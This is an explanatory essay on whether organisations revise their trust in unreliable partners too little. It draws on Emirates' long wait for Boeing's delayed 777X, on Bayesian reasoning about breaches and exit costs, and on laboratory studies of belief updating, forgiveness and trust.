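# Do organisations under-update on evidence that their coalition partners are unreliable?

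## What it means to under-update on a partner's reliability

Organisations make plans that depend on their partners' promises, as when a government counts on an ally to send troops or an airline counts on a manufacturer to deliver aircraft. When a partner breaks a promise, the organisation should expect less of the next one. It under-updates if it lowers that expectation by too little. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found this mistake in individuals. It is harder to establish whether organisations make it about their partners, because an organisation can lose most of its faith in a partner and still have good reason to stay in the partnership.

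Emirates, the Dubai airline, is in roughly that position with Boeing. In 2013 Boeing launched the 777X, a large twin-engine airliner, and aimed to have it in service by 2020. In October 2024 it postponed the first delivery again, from 2025 to 2026. Emirates' president, Tim Clark, complained of "multiple contractual shortfalls" and could not see how Boeing could make any meaningful forecast, FlightGlobal reported. A year later Boeing moved the date to 2027. Clark learned of this from the media, in the month his contract named for delivery, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates' Clark 'Miffed' At Boeing's Latest 777X Delay* (2025). Less than three weeks after he said so, Emirates ordered 65 more of the aircraft for $38 billion at list prices, which brought its total to 270, according to Dubai Media Office's *Emirates orders 65 additional Boeing 777X aircraft* (2025). In November 2026 the airline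 was still waiting for its first one. Clark hoped to get three to five at the end of 2027 and told reporters he was vague because Boeing was vague too, according to Khaleej Times' *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year* (2026).

Emirates appears to trust Boeing if you look only at its order book, but not if you listen only to Clark. The airline may have learned too little from six years of missed dates, or it may have learned that Boeing is unreliable but found no better supplier.

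### Terms

A **partner** is a state, party, firm or other body whose promised action an organisation's plan depends on. The partner's **reliability** is the probability that it does what it promised when the promise falls due, so it can differ from one promise to another. Clark could consistently put 95% on Boeing delivering the 777X at some point and 10% on Boeing delivering it by the contract date. Some organisations that seem stubborn about a partner turn out not to be once we check which promise their plan depends on.

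A **breach** occurs when a partner fails to keep a promise that has fallen due. On Clark's account of the contract, Boeing committed one in October 2025. Its announcement a year earlier that the date would slip is better described as an **adverse signal**. An adverse signal is a test result, incident, complaint or warning suggesting that a course of action is worse than the organisation believed. The term also covers cases without a partner, such as a bad safety test on a product a company is about to release.

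An organisation's **prior** is the probability it assigns to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and its **posterior** is the probability it assigns afterwards. An organisation **under-updates** when it revises its probability in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. An organisation that started out far too trusting can update perfectly and still end up too trusting, because the fault is in its prior, which needs a different remedy.

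### A measure of how far belief moves

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of unreliability are the probability that the partner will break the promise divided by the probability that it will keep it, so a reliability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the evidence is if the partner is unreliable than if it is reliable. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and leaves room for a weight, b, on the evidence:

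posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + b × log(likelihood ratio)

The organisation revises correctly when b = 1, under-updates when b is between 0 and 1, learns nothing when b = 0, and overreacts when b is above 1.

Suppose that an organisation puts a partner's reliability at 0.9, and then receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. The odds of unreliability rise from 1/9 to 1.5, and reliability falls to 0.4. An organisation with b = 0.5 receives the same evidence and stops at 0.71. (How large a ratio a real breach deserves is the next section's question; 13.5 is only a convenient number.)

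A single b is a simplification, since the weight people give to evidence depends on its strength. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two states was true. People gave too little weight to strong signals and too much to weak ones, treating the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. On average, perceived strength was 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the true strength on the logarithmic scale used above. Benjamin's (2018) survey of earlier experiments, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, had identified underinference as the dominant error, as one would expect if those experiments mostly used strong signals. For evidence with a ratio of 13.5, the formula implies a b of about 0.7, which would leave our organisation at 0.59.

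In the same experiment, people responded too little to the number of signals. That matters for partners like Boeing, whose failures tend to be a series of moderate slips. But the subjects were individuals, and the experimenters knew exactly how informative each signal was. Augenblick and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, researchers often can't observe either people's beliefs or the correct beliefs. A researcher who studies an airline or a foreign ministry usually has to start from its actions.

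### Why staying does not reveal belief

What an organisation did is a poor guide. Let a kept promise be worth B to it and let a broken one cost L. Let the best alternative be worth V, and let C be the **exit cost**: what the organisation loses by leaving or replacing the partner, apart from what it has already spent. If p is the partner's reliability, staying is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average and leaving is worth V − C. Staying is at least as good when

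p ≥ (L + V − C) / (B + L)

Suppose B = 10, L = 20 and V = 0. If leaving costs nothing, the threshold is 20/30, or 0.67. If leaving costs 15, it is 5/30, or 0.17. The table compares the three beliefs from the earlier example with these two thresholds.

| Reliability as the organisation sees it | Exit cost 0 (threshold 0.67) | Exit cost 15 (threshold 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (before the evidence) | stay | stay |
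| 0.71 (after it, with b = 0.5) | stay | stay |
| 0.4 (after it, with b = 1) | leave | stay |

In the first column, an organisation whose belief correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.4 leaves the partnership. One that stops at 0.71 stays because it expects a gain of about 1.3 when it should expect a loss of 8, so under-updating does real damage. In the second column, an organisation that updates correctly also expects to lose 8 by staying, but it stays because it would lose 15 by leaving. An outside observer therefore can't tell it apart from an organisation that has learned nothing.

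Under-updating does not always change the decision, even when exit is free. With these numbers, the organisation wrongly stays only if b is below about 0.58, and at the laboratory average of 0.7 it would still leave. Once C reaches L + V, the threshold is zero and no evidence of unreliability could justify leaving.

The formula covers one promise at one moment, but partnerships run for years. B therefore has to include whatever the partner may do later, and the option of leaving next year makes staying this year more attractive. Both refinements lower the threshold and make conduct even less informative.

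Emirates' threshold might be low because it has few alternatives to Boeing. Airbus has stopped making the A380, the other very large aircraft in the airline's fleet, and Clark said in March 2025 that neither manufacturer could offer many new aircraft before the end of the decade, according to The National's *Emirates' aircraft retrofit programme cost increases to $5 billion* (2025). The nearest substitute is the Airbus A350-1000, but Clark said in November 2023 that its Rolls-Royce engines would run for only a quarter of the time he needed between maintenance visits, according to Cyprus Mail's *Emirates holds off on Airbus A350 order in engine rift* (2023). Boeing's delays have still been expensive for Emirates. Clark said in ch-aviation's *Emirates eyes A350 order increase amid Boeing woes* that the airline would have had 85 new aircraft by then if Boeing had delivered on time.

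### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

An organisation that stays with a doubtful partner may have revised its belief too little, or it may have revised it properly and found exit too costly. It may also be giving weight to **sunk cost**, meaning money, effort or lives that no later decision can recover. Sunk cost should not affect the threshold, because the organisation has lost it whether it stays or goes. But a decision-maker who feels bound by past spending behaves as though the exit cost, C, were larger than it is. Someone who adds 15 to C for money already spent will make every choice in the table's right-hand column while facing the exit cost of the left. Such a person may also put more into a failing course of action after bad news about it, which is called **escalation of commitment** (a later section reports the experiments). The three causes can operate together, and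 in large organisations they probably often do.

The most direct test is to ask the people in charge for a forecast. If they put the partner's reliability at 0.4 and stay, their belief has moved, and something other than under-updating explains why they stay. Clark has publicly forecast delivery dates for years, and FlightGlobal notes that he correctly predicted several of Boeing's earlier misses. But his own dates have slipped too. In ch-aviation's *Emirates chief expects further B777X delays*, from about spring 2024, he expected the first aircraft at the end of 2025, or in 2026 with bad luck. By October 2025 he had been expecting the second half of 2026, perhaps spring 2027. In July 2026 he gave the second quarter of 2027 in The National's *Emirates boss uses Farnborough to air industry frustration over delivery delays* (2026). By November he expected the end of 2027, so his forecast had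 slipped by two years in about two and a half years.

A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should sometimes be too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small. Economists similarly suspect that investors underreacted to an earnings announcement when the share price keeps drifting in its initial direction afterwards. The forecasts here therefore show some sign of a b below 1, even though they come from a man famous for doubting Boeing. But the evidence is thin, because there are only four forecasts about one aircraft, and new problems kept arising between them. A structural part failed in August 2024 and stopped the test flights, and a strike shut the production line that autumn. Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Boeing blamed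 an engine seal for pushing some tests into 2027. A run of bad luck would produce the same pattern of revisions. A customer in dispute with its supplier also has reason to sound gloomier in public than it is, just as a government has reason to sound confident in an ally, so internal budgets and planning documents are better evidence than speeches.

**Hedging** means keeping a partner while building protection against its failure. It costs money and is useful mainly when the partner fails, so it is harder to fake than a forecast. If a payment of 5 would cut the loss from a broken promise from 20 to 8, it is worthwhile only when the partner's reliability is below about 0.58. The organisation whose estimate of reliability has fallen to 0.4 will buy the protection, but the one whose estimate stopped at 0.71 will not.

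Emirates has hedged heavily. By March 2025 it planned to spend about $5 billion refurbishing 220 older aircraft to keep them flying, and Clark told The National that he took the decision because he could see the problems coming. He has described an order for 35 smaller Boeing 787s as a possible backstop, though that also depends on Boeing. In July 2026 he refused the first 10 or 11 777-9s off the line, some of them built in 2019, but kept the order itself (Travel Extra, *‘Baked bean tins’*, 2026). All this strongly suggests that the airline has learned something. But a hedge shows only that belief in the partner's reliability fell below some level, not that it fell far enough. Emirates also has another reason to refurbish, which is to install premium-economy cabins. Hedging changes the decision to stay as well, because a hedged organisation can sensibly stay with a worse partner. Once the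 organisation in the example has paid for its protection, it loses 8 instead of 20 when a promise is broken, and its threshold with free exit drops from 0.67 to 0.44.

Conduct becomes more informative when a value in the formula changes. If a new alternative worth 10 appears while exit still costs 15, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.5. An organisation that stayed only because of exit costs, with its belief at 0.4, now leaves. One that under-updated and believes 0.71 stays, and so does one that cannot let go of its past investment. Clark announced such a test in November 2023. The day after a $50 billion order for 777Xs, he said he would buy 35 to 50 A350-1000s if Rolls-Royce made the engines more durable and cheaper to maintain. By June 2026 he had still not seen enough progress. Even if the engines improve, 50 aircraft would supplement an order of 270 rather than replace it.

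A change of leader can help distinguish the two remaining explanations. The new leader has the same partner, alternatives and exit cost, but did not make the original investment. If she shares her predecessor's forecast but ends the partnership, the past investment probably kept him in it. The comparison is rarely that clear, because a new leader may have a different forecast, and boards often appoint one when they have already decided to change course. It has not been possible at Emirates, because Clark has spoken for the airline throughout.

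Exit costs can explain why Emirates kept its existing orders, but they cannot by themselves explain why it ordered 65 more aircraft, because declining to buy more would have forfeited nothing it already had. Inquirer Business' *Emirates slams Boeing over 777X jet delays* reports that the airline cancelled 24 of its 777X orders in 2019 and was down to 126 two years later. It has since more than doubled that figure. There is a reasonable case for the purchase. Clark had spoken of locking in production slots for the mid-2030s, deliveries now run to 2038, and the contract lets Emirates switch to a larger version that he has long wanted. On that reading, the airline was relying on a different promise, that Boeing will be building these aircraft steadily in ten years' time, and the dates missed in the 2020s are only weak evidence about that. A less charitable reading is that the purchase was escalation.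 The delivery forecast that Emirates' planners were using when they signed would be strong evidence of which reading is right.

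## How much a broken promise should change a belief

Suppose partners are either reliable, keeping 90% of their promises, or unreliable, keeping 40%. An organisation thinks its partner is reliable with probability 0.8, and then the partner breaks a promise. Reliable partners do this 10% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, so the likelihood ratio is 6. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the partner is unreliable rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the probability that it is reliable falls to 0.4. A second broken promise multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 9:1, and the probability falls to 0.1.

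The organisation's plan, though, depends on whether the partner keeps its next promise, not on the partner's type. After one breach, the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.60, down from 0.80. This is a much smaller fall than the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 in the probability that the partner is the reliable type, but it can be enough to justify leaving. With the payoffs used earlier and free exit, staying made sense only if the partner had at least a 0.67 chance of keeping its promise, so this organisation should leave after a single breach.

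A kept promise is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so it takes slightly more than two of them to offset one breach. An organisation updates too quickly if it fully regains its trust after one kept promise, and too slowly if it still holds the breach against its partner after ten.

These figures depend on two disputable assumptions: the prior and how often reliable partners break promises. An organisation that started at 0.95, perhaps because the partnership is old, should still be at 0.76 after the breach, while one that started at 0.5 should be at 0.14. If reliable partners kept 99% of their promises instead of 90%, the same breach would have a ratio of 60 and would lower the belief from 0.8 to 0.06. A single breach is therefore the strongest evidence in fields where reliable partners almost never commit one, so a missed payment between banks should change the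 belief more than a late aircraft.

### When a breach should count for less

Organisations often can't be sure that a breach took place, because reports get garbled and a partner that did its part may look as if it hadn't. Suppose 20% of occasions look like a breach whatever the partner does. A reliable partner then appears to break its promise 28% of the time (the 20%, plus a tenth of the remaining 80%) and an unreliable one 68% of the time. The ratio of the two rates drops from 6 to about 2.4, and one apparent breach lowers the belief that the partner is reliable only to 0.62.

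| Breaches in a row | Clear: belief that the partner is reliable | Clear: chance it keeps the next promise | Noisy: belief that the partner is reliable | Noisy: chance it keeps the next promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

With a threshold of 0.67, the organisation should leave after one clear breach, but after one noisy breach it should wait for a second. Noise also makes under-updating harder to prove, because an organisation that gives a clear breach only half its proper weight (b = 0.5) ends up with the same belief, 0.62, as one that gives a noisy breach full weight. To show that an organisation has under-updated, a critic has to show that the breach was clear.

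A breach may also have happened in circumstances unlike those the partner will face next. A supplier's failure during a pandemic is weak evidence of how it will perform in an ordinary year. If there is an even chance that the partner's past conduct has no bearing on its conduct next time, the belief should settle halfway between 0.4 and 0.8, at 0.6. For military alliances, *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford, 2023) cites earlier work by Leeds that found changes in military capabilities, in either direction, to be among the strongest predictors of wartime violations. A state that has grown much stronger or weaker may no longer value a commitment as it did when it signed. A breach during such a change is therefore a poor guide to how the ally will behave once its position is stable. The same finding is also a reason to trust an ally less while its capabilities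 are changing, even if it has not yet broken a commitment.

Sometimes a partner changes because it has new leaders or new interests. If the new leaders are effectively a fresh draw from the same pool, the belief should go back to 0.8. It should go back only part of the way if the old failures came from problems that remain after the leaders leave, such as an empty treasury or a badly run factory. The reset also has to cover the promises the partner kept. If an organisation forgets only the breaches at every change of leadership, it will become steadily more trusting, whatever the partner does.

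The last reason applies mainly to promises of protection. An adversary decides when to test them, and it prefers occasions when it expects the protector to stay away. Suppose an ally would honour its promise in 90 of 100 conceivable crises, and an adversary can guess fairly well which 10 are the exceptions. If the adversary starts 12 crises, including 6 of those 10, historians will record that the ally failed half the time. They would judge its general reliability better if they also counted the 88 crises the adversary did not dare to start.

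That correction is easy to misuse, because a partner's reliability concerns only the promises that fall due. If adversaries decide when promises fall due, and keep choosing as well as before, 50% is the right forecast for the next crisis. The 90% figure is relevant to other questions, such as how many attacks the alliance deters.

Selection can also hide unreliability. In Johnson and Wolford's model, challengers target states whose allies look unreliable, but those states know that their allies may abandon them, so they make concessions rather than risk war, and the allies' promise to fight is never tested. Their data on disputes from 1816 to 2000 fit this account. Alliances that looked less reliable were worse at preventing disputes, but the disputes were less likely to escalate. They did not observe beliefs about reliability, and used recent shifts in allies' military capabilities as a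 stand-in. If they are right, some of the least reliable allies have broken no promises because their partners made concessions instead of relying on them. The number of observed breaches could therefore overstate or understate how unreliable an ally is.

### Why forgiveness can pay

All of these are reasons to change a belief less. An organisation can also have good reason to give a partner another chance even after its belief has changed a lot. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate, giving something up so that the other gains more, or to defect, giving up nothing. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but players who expect to meet again can do better by cooperating as long as the other does.

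Errors make reciprocal cooperation fragile. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 8, so two cooperating players each earn 6 per round. Both play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation and then copying the other's previous move. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating until another error interrupts them. While this lasts, each earns 8 in one round and loses 2 in the next, an average of 3. Players who respond to a single defection by never cooperating again do even worse. If one move in eight goes wrong, two such players who intend to cooperate have an 88% chance of at least one accidental defection within eight rounds.

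Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, put 384 people in this position at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, and in the main treatments the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's intended move. Players knew these probabilities. They learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the session.

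At the three higher ratios, people showed leniency, meaning they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, 63% to 67% of the time. In a version without errors, at the highest ratio, they did so 42% of the time. Leniency was much rarer at the ratio of 1.5 (17% in the paper's text, 29% in one of its tables). Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error and stopped cooperating only after two or three. Forgiveness, meaning a return to cooperation after punishing a partner, was less common, occurring in about a third of possible cases at the two highest ratios and 15% to 18% at the two lowest.

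The researchers then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per pairing against the mix of strategies that people seemed to be using.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Never cooperate again after two rounds in a row with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
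| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

When cooperation is worth little, constant defection does best. At a ratio of 2, it is worth overlooking one bad round but not two. At a ratio of 4, the most patient strategy in the table earns 41% more than constant defection, but only 2% more than tit-for-tat. The case for some forgiveness is therefore much stronger than the case for overlooking the first offence.

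A player in this game can be patient without having a high opinion of the partner. Someone who always means to defect does so 7/8 of the time, and someone who means to cooperate defects 1/8 of the time, so a defection in the first round has a likelihood ratio of 7. At the highest benefit-to-cost ratio, the researchers estimated that 23% of players always meant to defect. If all the others meant to cooperate, a player who saw a first-round defection should have lowered the probability that the partner meant well from 0.77 to 0.32. The most successful strategy people used would still have cooperated in the next round, because another attempt meant giving up 2 points and a working partnership earned 6 a round. Someone watching only the moves might mistake that for a failure to learn.

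Giving up on cooperation early also stops people from gathering evidence about it. At the highest ratio, 16% of the players defected in more than 85% of all rounds. The researchers suggest that such players hardly ever tried cooperation and so could not find out that it paid better.

Partners can exploit leniency, however. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation from a strategy that waits for two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues found that some strategies that open with a defection would have earned more than any that people used, by 0.2% at the highest ratio and about 5% at the ratio of 2. Nobody seems to have discovered them in a 90-minute session, but a supplier or an ally has years to notice that the first breach goes unpunished. The players also knew the exact error rate and could not switch partners. An organisation usually has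 to estimate how often honest mistakes happen, partly from what the partner says about them, and it may have better alternatives than mutual defection.

One finding from the experiment has been replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one, and 11 gave a significant result in the original direction. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the study and as a success. They tested only whether people cooperate more at a ratio of 2 than at 1.5, not whether leniency and forgiveness are profitable. Dreber worked on both studies, although the replication team published its plan in advance.

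### Small breaches that add up

An organisation can be wrong to excuse several small breaches together even if it would be right to excuse each one alone. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on one test and 20% of those who test positive on another. If the tests err independently, a baby who is positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait.

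A positive result on the second test raises the probability from 1% to 20%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, so the test is informative even though most of the babies it flags are healthy. The first test has a ratio of 231. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of this question to students in New York and at the University of East Anglia, with about 90 answering each version. In the three versions that asked about a single case of a very rare trait or outcome, between 1% and 3% got it right. The second positive result adds to the first, so the answer should be above the larger of the two percentages, but only about a fifth of these students gave one that high. Nobody got it right in another version, which asked about two people with different pairs of test results for a very rare trait. Many students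 averaged the two numbers. Someone who does this with warnings about a partner will become less alarmed when a milder warning follows a serious one. The survey shows that people make this mistake easily, but it doesn't measure how often organisations make it, because the students earned nothing for accuracy and the questions weren't about partners. The results fit the earlier finding by Augenblick and colleagues that people respond too little to the number of signals.

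A minor slip, such as a late report or a slightly short payment, might be only twice as likely from an unreliable partner as from a reliable one. If a manager's belief that a partner is reliable starts at 0.8, one such slip lowers it to 0.67, and the manager can fairly say that the partner is probably still reliable. Five in a row should lower it to 0.11. If the manager accepts an excuse each time and goes back to 0.8, the belief never falls below 0.67. Some of the excuses may be true, but an excuse cancels a slip completely only if a reliable partner would have been just as likely as an unreliable one to slip, and a reliable partner would seldom need five excuses in a row.

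The opposite mistake is to count the apparent breaches and ignore the occasions without one. In the noisy version of the main example, three apparent breaches on three occasions lower the belief that the partner is reliable to 0.22. Three on ten occasions should raise it to 0.99, because even a reliable partner appears to fail 28% of the time.

The slips also have to be independent to count as separate evidence. If one faulty part makes a manufacturer miss three delivery dates, that is closer to one breach than to three. Boeing's delays to the 777X had several causes, so they are harder to treat as one piece of bad luck, although one cause, the strike, is weak evidence about its engineering.

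## How people revise beliefs about others in experiments

Much of the evidence that people revise their beliefs too little comes from experiments with bags of poker chips. In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues described two bags to people, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the reverse. Suppose an experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

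Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of that bag, and each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four reds, so the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Edwards reported in 1968 that people typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8. An answer of 0.7 would be right after a single red chip. These answers imply that b, the weight on the evidence, was about 0.25 to 0.4.

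Edwards (2013) wrote in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reissue of his 1968 survey, that people's opinions changed in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule required, but not by enough. He called this conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the shortfall did not depend on the prior and did not fade as more data came in. It shrank when each piece of data was less informative, and people learned more when the experimenters paid them according to their answers.

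Researchers disagreed about why people revised their beliefs too little. People might misjudge how informative a single chip is, or they might judge each chip well and combine the chips badly. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, suggested instead that people may hold roughly the right belief but avoid extreme numbers when they report it. Participants may also have doubted the experimenter's description of the bags, which would justify a smaller revision. The cause matters outside the laboratory because an official who believes the probability that a partner is unreliable is 0.97 but reports 0.8 can still plan sensibly, while one who really believes it is 0.8 will take too few precautions.

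### Weak and strong evidence

Edwards and his successors gave people fairly strong evidence. Benjamin's survey covers 21 papers with this kind of design, and whenever people in them saw only one signal, it was at least as informative as a chip from a 60/40 bag. Augenblick and colleagues found the opposite error with weaker signals and proposed an explanation.

In their model, people know which way to revise a belief but have only a rough idea of how far. Because they know their estimate of the evidence's strength is rough, they pull it towards the strength that evidence usually has. Someone with no idea of the strength would revise by the same moderate amount every time, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. Someone with a rough idea makes the same mistake to a lesser degree.

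The exponent in the researchers' formula for perceived strength measures how well people tell strong evidence from weak, and would be 1 if people's estimates were perfect. It was 0.76 in the main experiment and fell to 0.56 in a harder version with two decks of cards that weren't mirror images of each other. People also did better with practice, and those who scored well on a short reasoning test made the error less.

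In the main experiment, people gave evidence too much weight when its likelihood ratio was below about 1.8 and too little when it was above that. A ratio of 1.8 is roughly the evidence from one card when 64% of a deck is of one suit. In a follow-up with another 500 people and unequal priors, the threshold was about 2.1. People treated the strongest evidence in the main experiment, where ratios reached 20, as about two-thirds as strong as it was.

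Card problems resemble a maths exam, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence of who will win than an early one. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight implied by a model based on past games, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the weight it implied.

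They then looked at markets, where nobody knows how informative each event is, using a property of correct beliefs. If p is the probability of an outcome, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about it, and the squared changes in a Bayesian's p should on average add up to the fall in that uncertainty. If a belief goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and back, the squared changes add up to 0.0018, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. Anyone's beliefs will do this occasionally, but a person whose beliefs do it all the time is overreacting.

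Across more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, prices moved too much early in games and generally too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired. Other biases can also make prices move too much, so the market results support the experiments but wouldn't establish the pattern on their own. The test needs only dated probabilities and outcomes, so an airline or a ministry could apply it to itself if it had recorded a lot of forecasts about its partners.

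If people judge evidence about partners the way they judge cards, they will overreact to a vague remark and underreact to a clear breach. The table applies the formula from the main experiment to an organisation that initially puts the probability that its partner is reliable at 0.8. The remark is 1.1 times as likely from an unreliable partner as from a reliable one, and the breach is the one from the earlier example.

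| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Belief the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague remark | 1.1 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Ten vague remarks, one at a time | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| One plain breach | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A single remark hardly matters. Ten remarks carry about half as much evidence as the breach on the logarithmic scale, yet they damage the partner's standing slightly more. This effect depends on the remarks arriving separately. People respond too little to the number of signals they see together, so ten remarks collected in one memo would probably have less effect.

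Difficulty combining evidence seems to have been a large part of the problem with Edwards's chips too. For one signal as strong as all 12 chips together, which is slightly beyond the range the researchers tested, the formula gives about 0.90. That is well above the 0.7 to 0.8 that people gave, so the formula accounts for only about half of their shortfall from the correct answer, measured in log-odds.

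The error over the breach would not change the decision here. A belief of 0.50 implies a 0.65 chance that the partner keeps its next promise, which is below the 0.67 needed to justify staying when exit is free.

### Judging the partner and predicting its next move

Most people don't calculate their forecast of a partner's conduct from their belief about the partner, although that last step assumes they do. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told people about firms that were either good, with share-price growth averaging 100 a month, or bad, with an average of 0. People saw one month's growth. In one part of the experiment they gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast the next month's growth.

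The percentage probability that the firm is good and the forecast of its growth next month should be the same number. Suppose half of the firms are good, monthly growth has a standard deviation of 100, and this firm grew by 120. The probability that it is good rises from 50% to 67%, so the best forecast for next month is 67.

When people judged what kind of firm it was, they updated too little in 61% of their answers and too much in 24%. When they forecast growth, they updated too little in 40% and too much in 53%. The difference came largely from rules of thumb. People kept the prior in 30% of the judgments about the firm and 23% of the forecasts. In another 21% of the forecasts, they answered as though they were certain of the firm's type, which in the example means a forecast of 100, and in 12% they repeated the latest figure, 120. Showing people their own judgment of the firm while they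 were forecasting made little difference. These percentages are from a draft, and the published version, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), reports the same gap.

Applied to a partner, this finding means that an organisation could think too well of its partner and still be too pessimistic about the next delivery. In the earlier example, one clear breach should lower the chance that the partner keeps its next promise from 0.80 to 0.60. A manager who becomes certain that the partner is the unreliable type will say 0.40, and one who expects the last outcome to repeat will say zero. The wording of the question also matters. The gap disappeared when the researchers rephrased the forecasting question so that it no longer resembled the figures people had been using as shortcuts. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, Fan concludes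 that anyone studying such errors outside the laboratory must first find out how people understand the problem they face.

Tim Clark was predicting an outcome when he forecast dates for the Boeing 777X, yet he seems to have revised too little, since his dates kept slipping in the same direction. This may be because delays to an aircraft programme last, with a year lost in testing pushing back every later delivery. Augenblick and colleagues note that other researchers have repeatedly found less overreaction in forecasts when changes are more persistent, and often underreaction when they are close to permanent.

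Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain all these results by limited attention. How much news should change a belief depends on several features of the situation, such as how precise the news is or how long its effects last. On their account, people start from the size of revision that experience has taught them to expect, then adjust it only partly, and only for the features they notice. Neglecting one feature makes them overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting several can make them too sensitive to another feature, so that they overreact to weak and strong signals alike.

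For example, a manager used to late suppliers might treat a bank's missed payment as another late delivery and overlook most of what makes it alarming. The account fits this case, but it could also fit a manager who panicked. It is useful for prediction only if one knows beforehand which features people will overlook. Bastianello and Imas support it with experiments in which they could control those features, which an outsider watching a foreign ministry usually can't do.

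### When the evidence is about a person

In experiments with cards and firms, researchers tell people what prior to hold. Trust in a partner usually comes from experience, and Augenblick and colleagues caution that someone told to start at 80% may revise differently from someone who has come to believe 80%. Experiments on trust between people come closer to testing beliefs formed through experience.

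In a trust game, a player can keep some money or hand it to a partner. Money handed over grows, and the partner then shares it or keeps it all. Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward during the trust game*, had people play repeatedly with three fictional partners. The players first read life stories that made one partner look admirable, one ordinary and one suspect. All three partners shared at the same rate, but the players trusted the admirable one more throughout the game.

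This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a player expects the admirable partner to share in 90% of rounds, and the partner shares in 10 of 20. If the biography was worth as much as 10 earlier rounds, the expectation should fall to 63%. If it was worth 100, the expectation should fall only to 83%. A short biography of a stranger hardly seems worth 100 rounds of direct experience, but the experiment had no correct figure to compare the players' expectations with.

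The brain scans are better evidence that reputation interfered with learning. The caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from reward, responded differently when an ordinary partner shared than when they kept. This difference was weak for the suspect partner and absent for the admirable one. Activity in this region suggests that the players treated these two partners' choices as less informative. But the study was small, and a weaker response in one region doesn't measure how far the players' beliefs moved.

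*Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys, Rutledge and colleagues, 2018) found that a bad reputation is easier to lose than a good one, which suggests that reputations don't blunt learning in general. Participants predicted strangers' choices between sparing another person painful electric shocks and taking more money, and saw what each stranger chose. From time to time they rated the stranger's character and how certain they were about it. They were less certain about strangers who behaved badly, and changed their minds about them faster. Given that uncertainty, the faster revision followed Bayes' rule, because a less certain belief should move more when new evidence arrives. The researchers suggest that faster revision helps people forgive someone they have misjudged.

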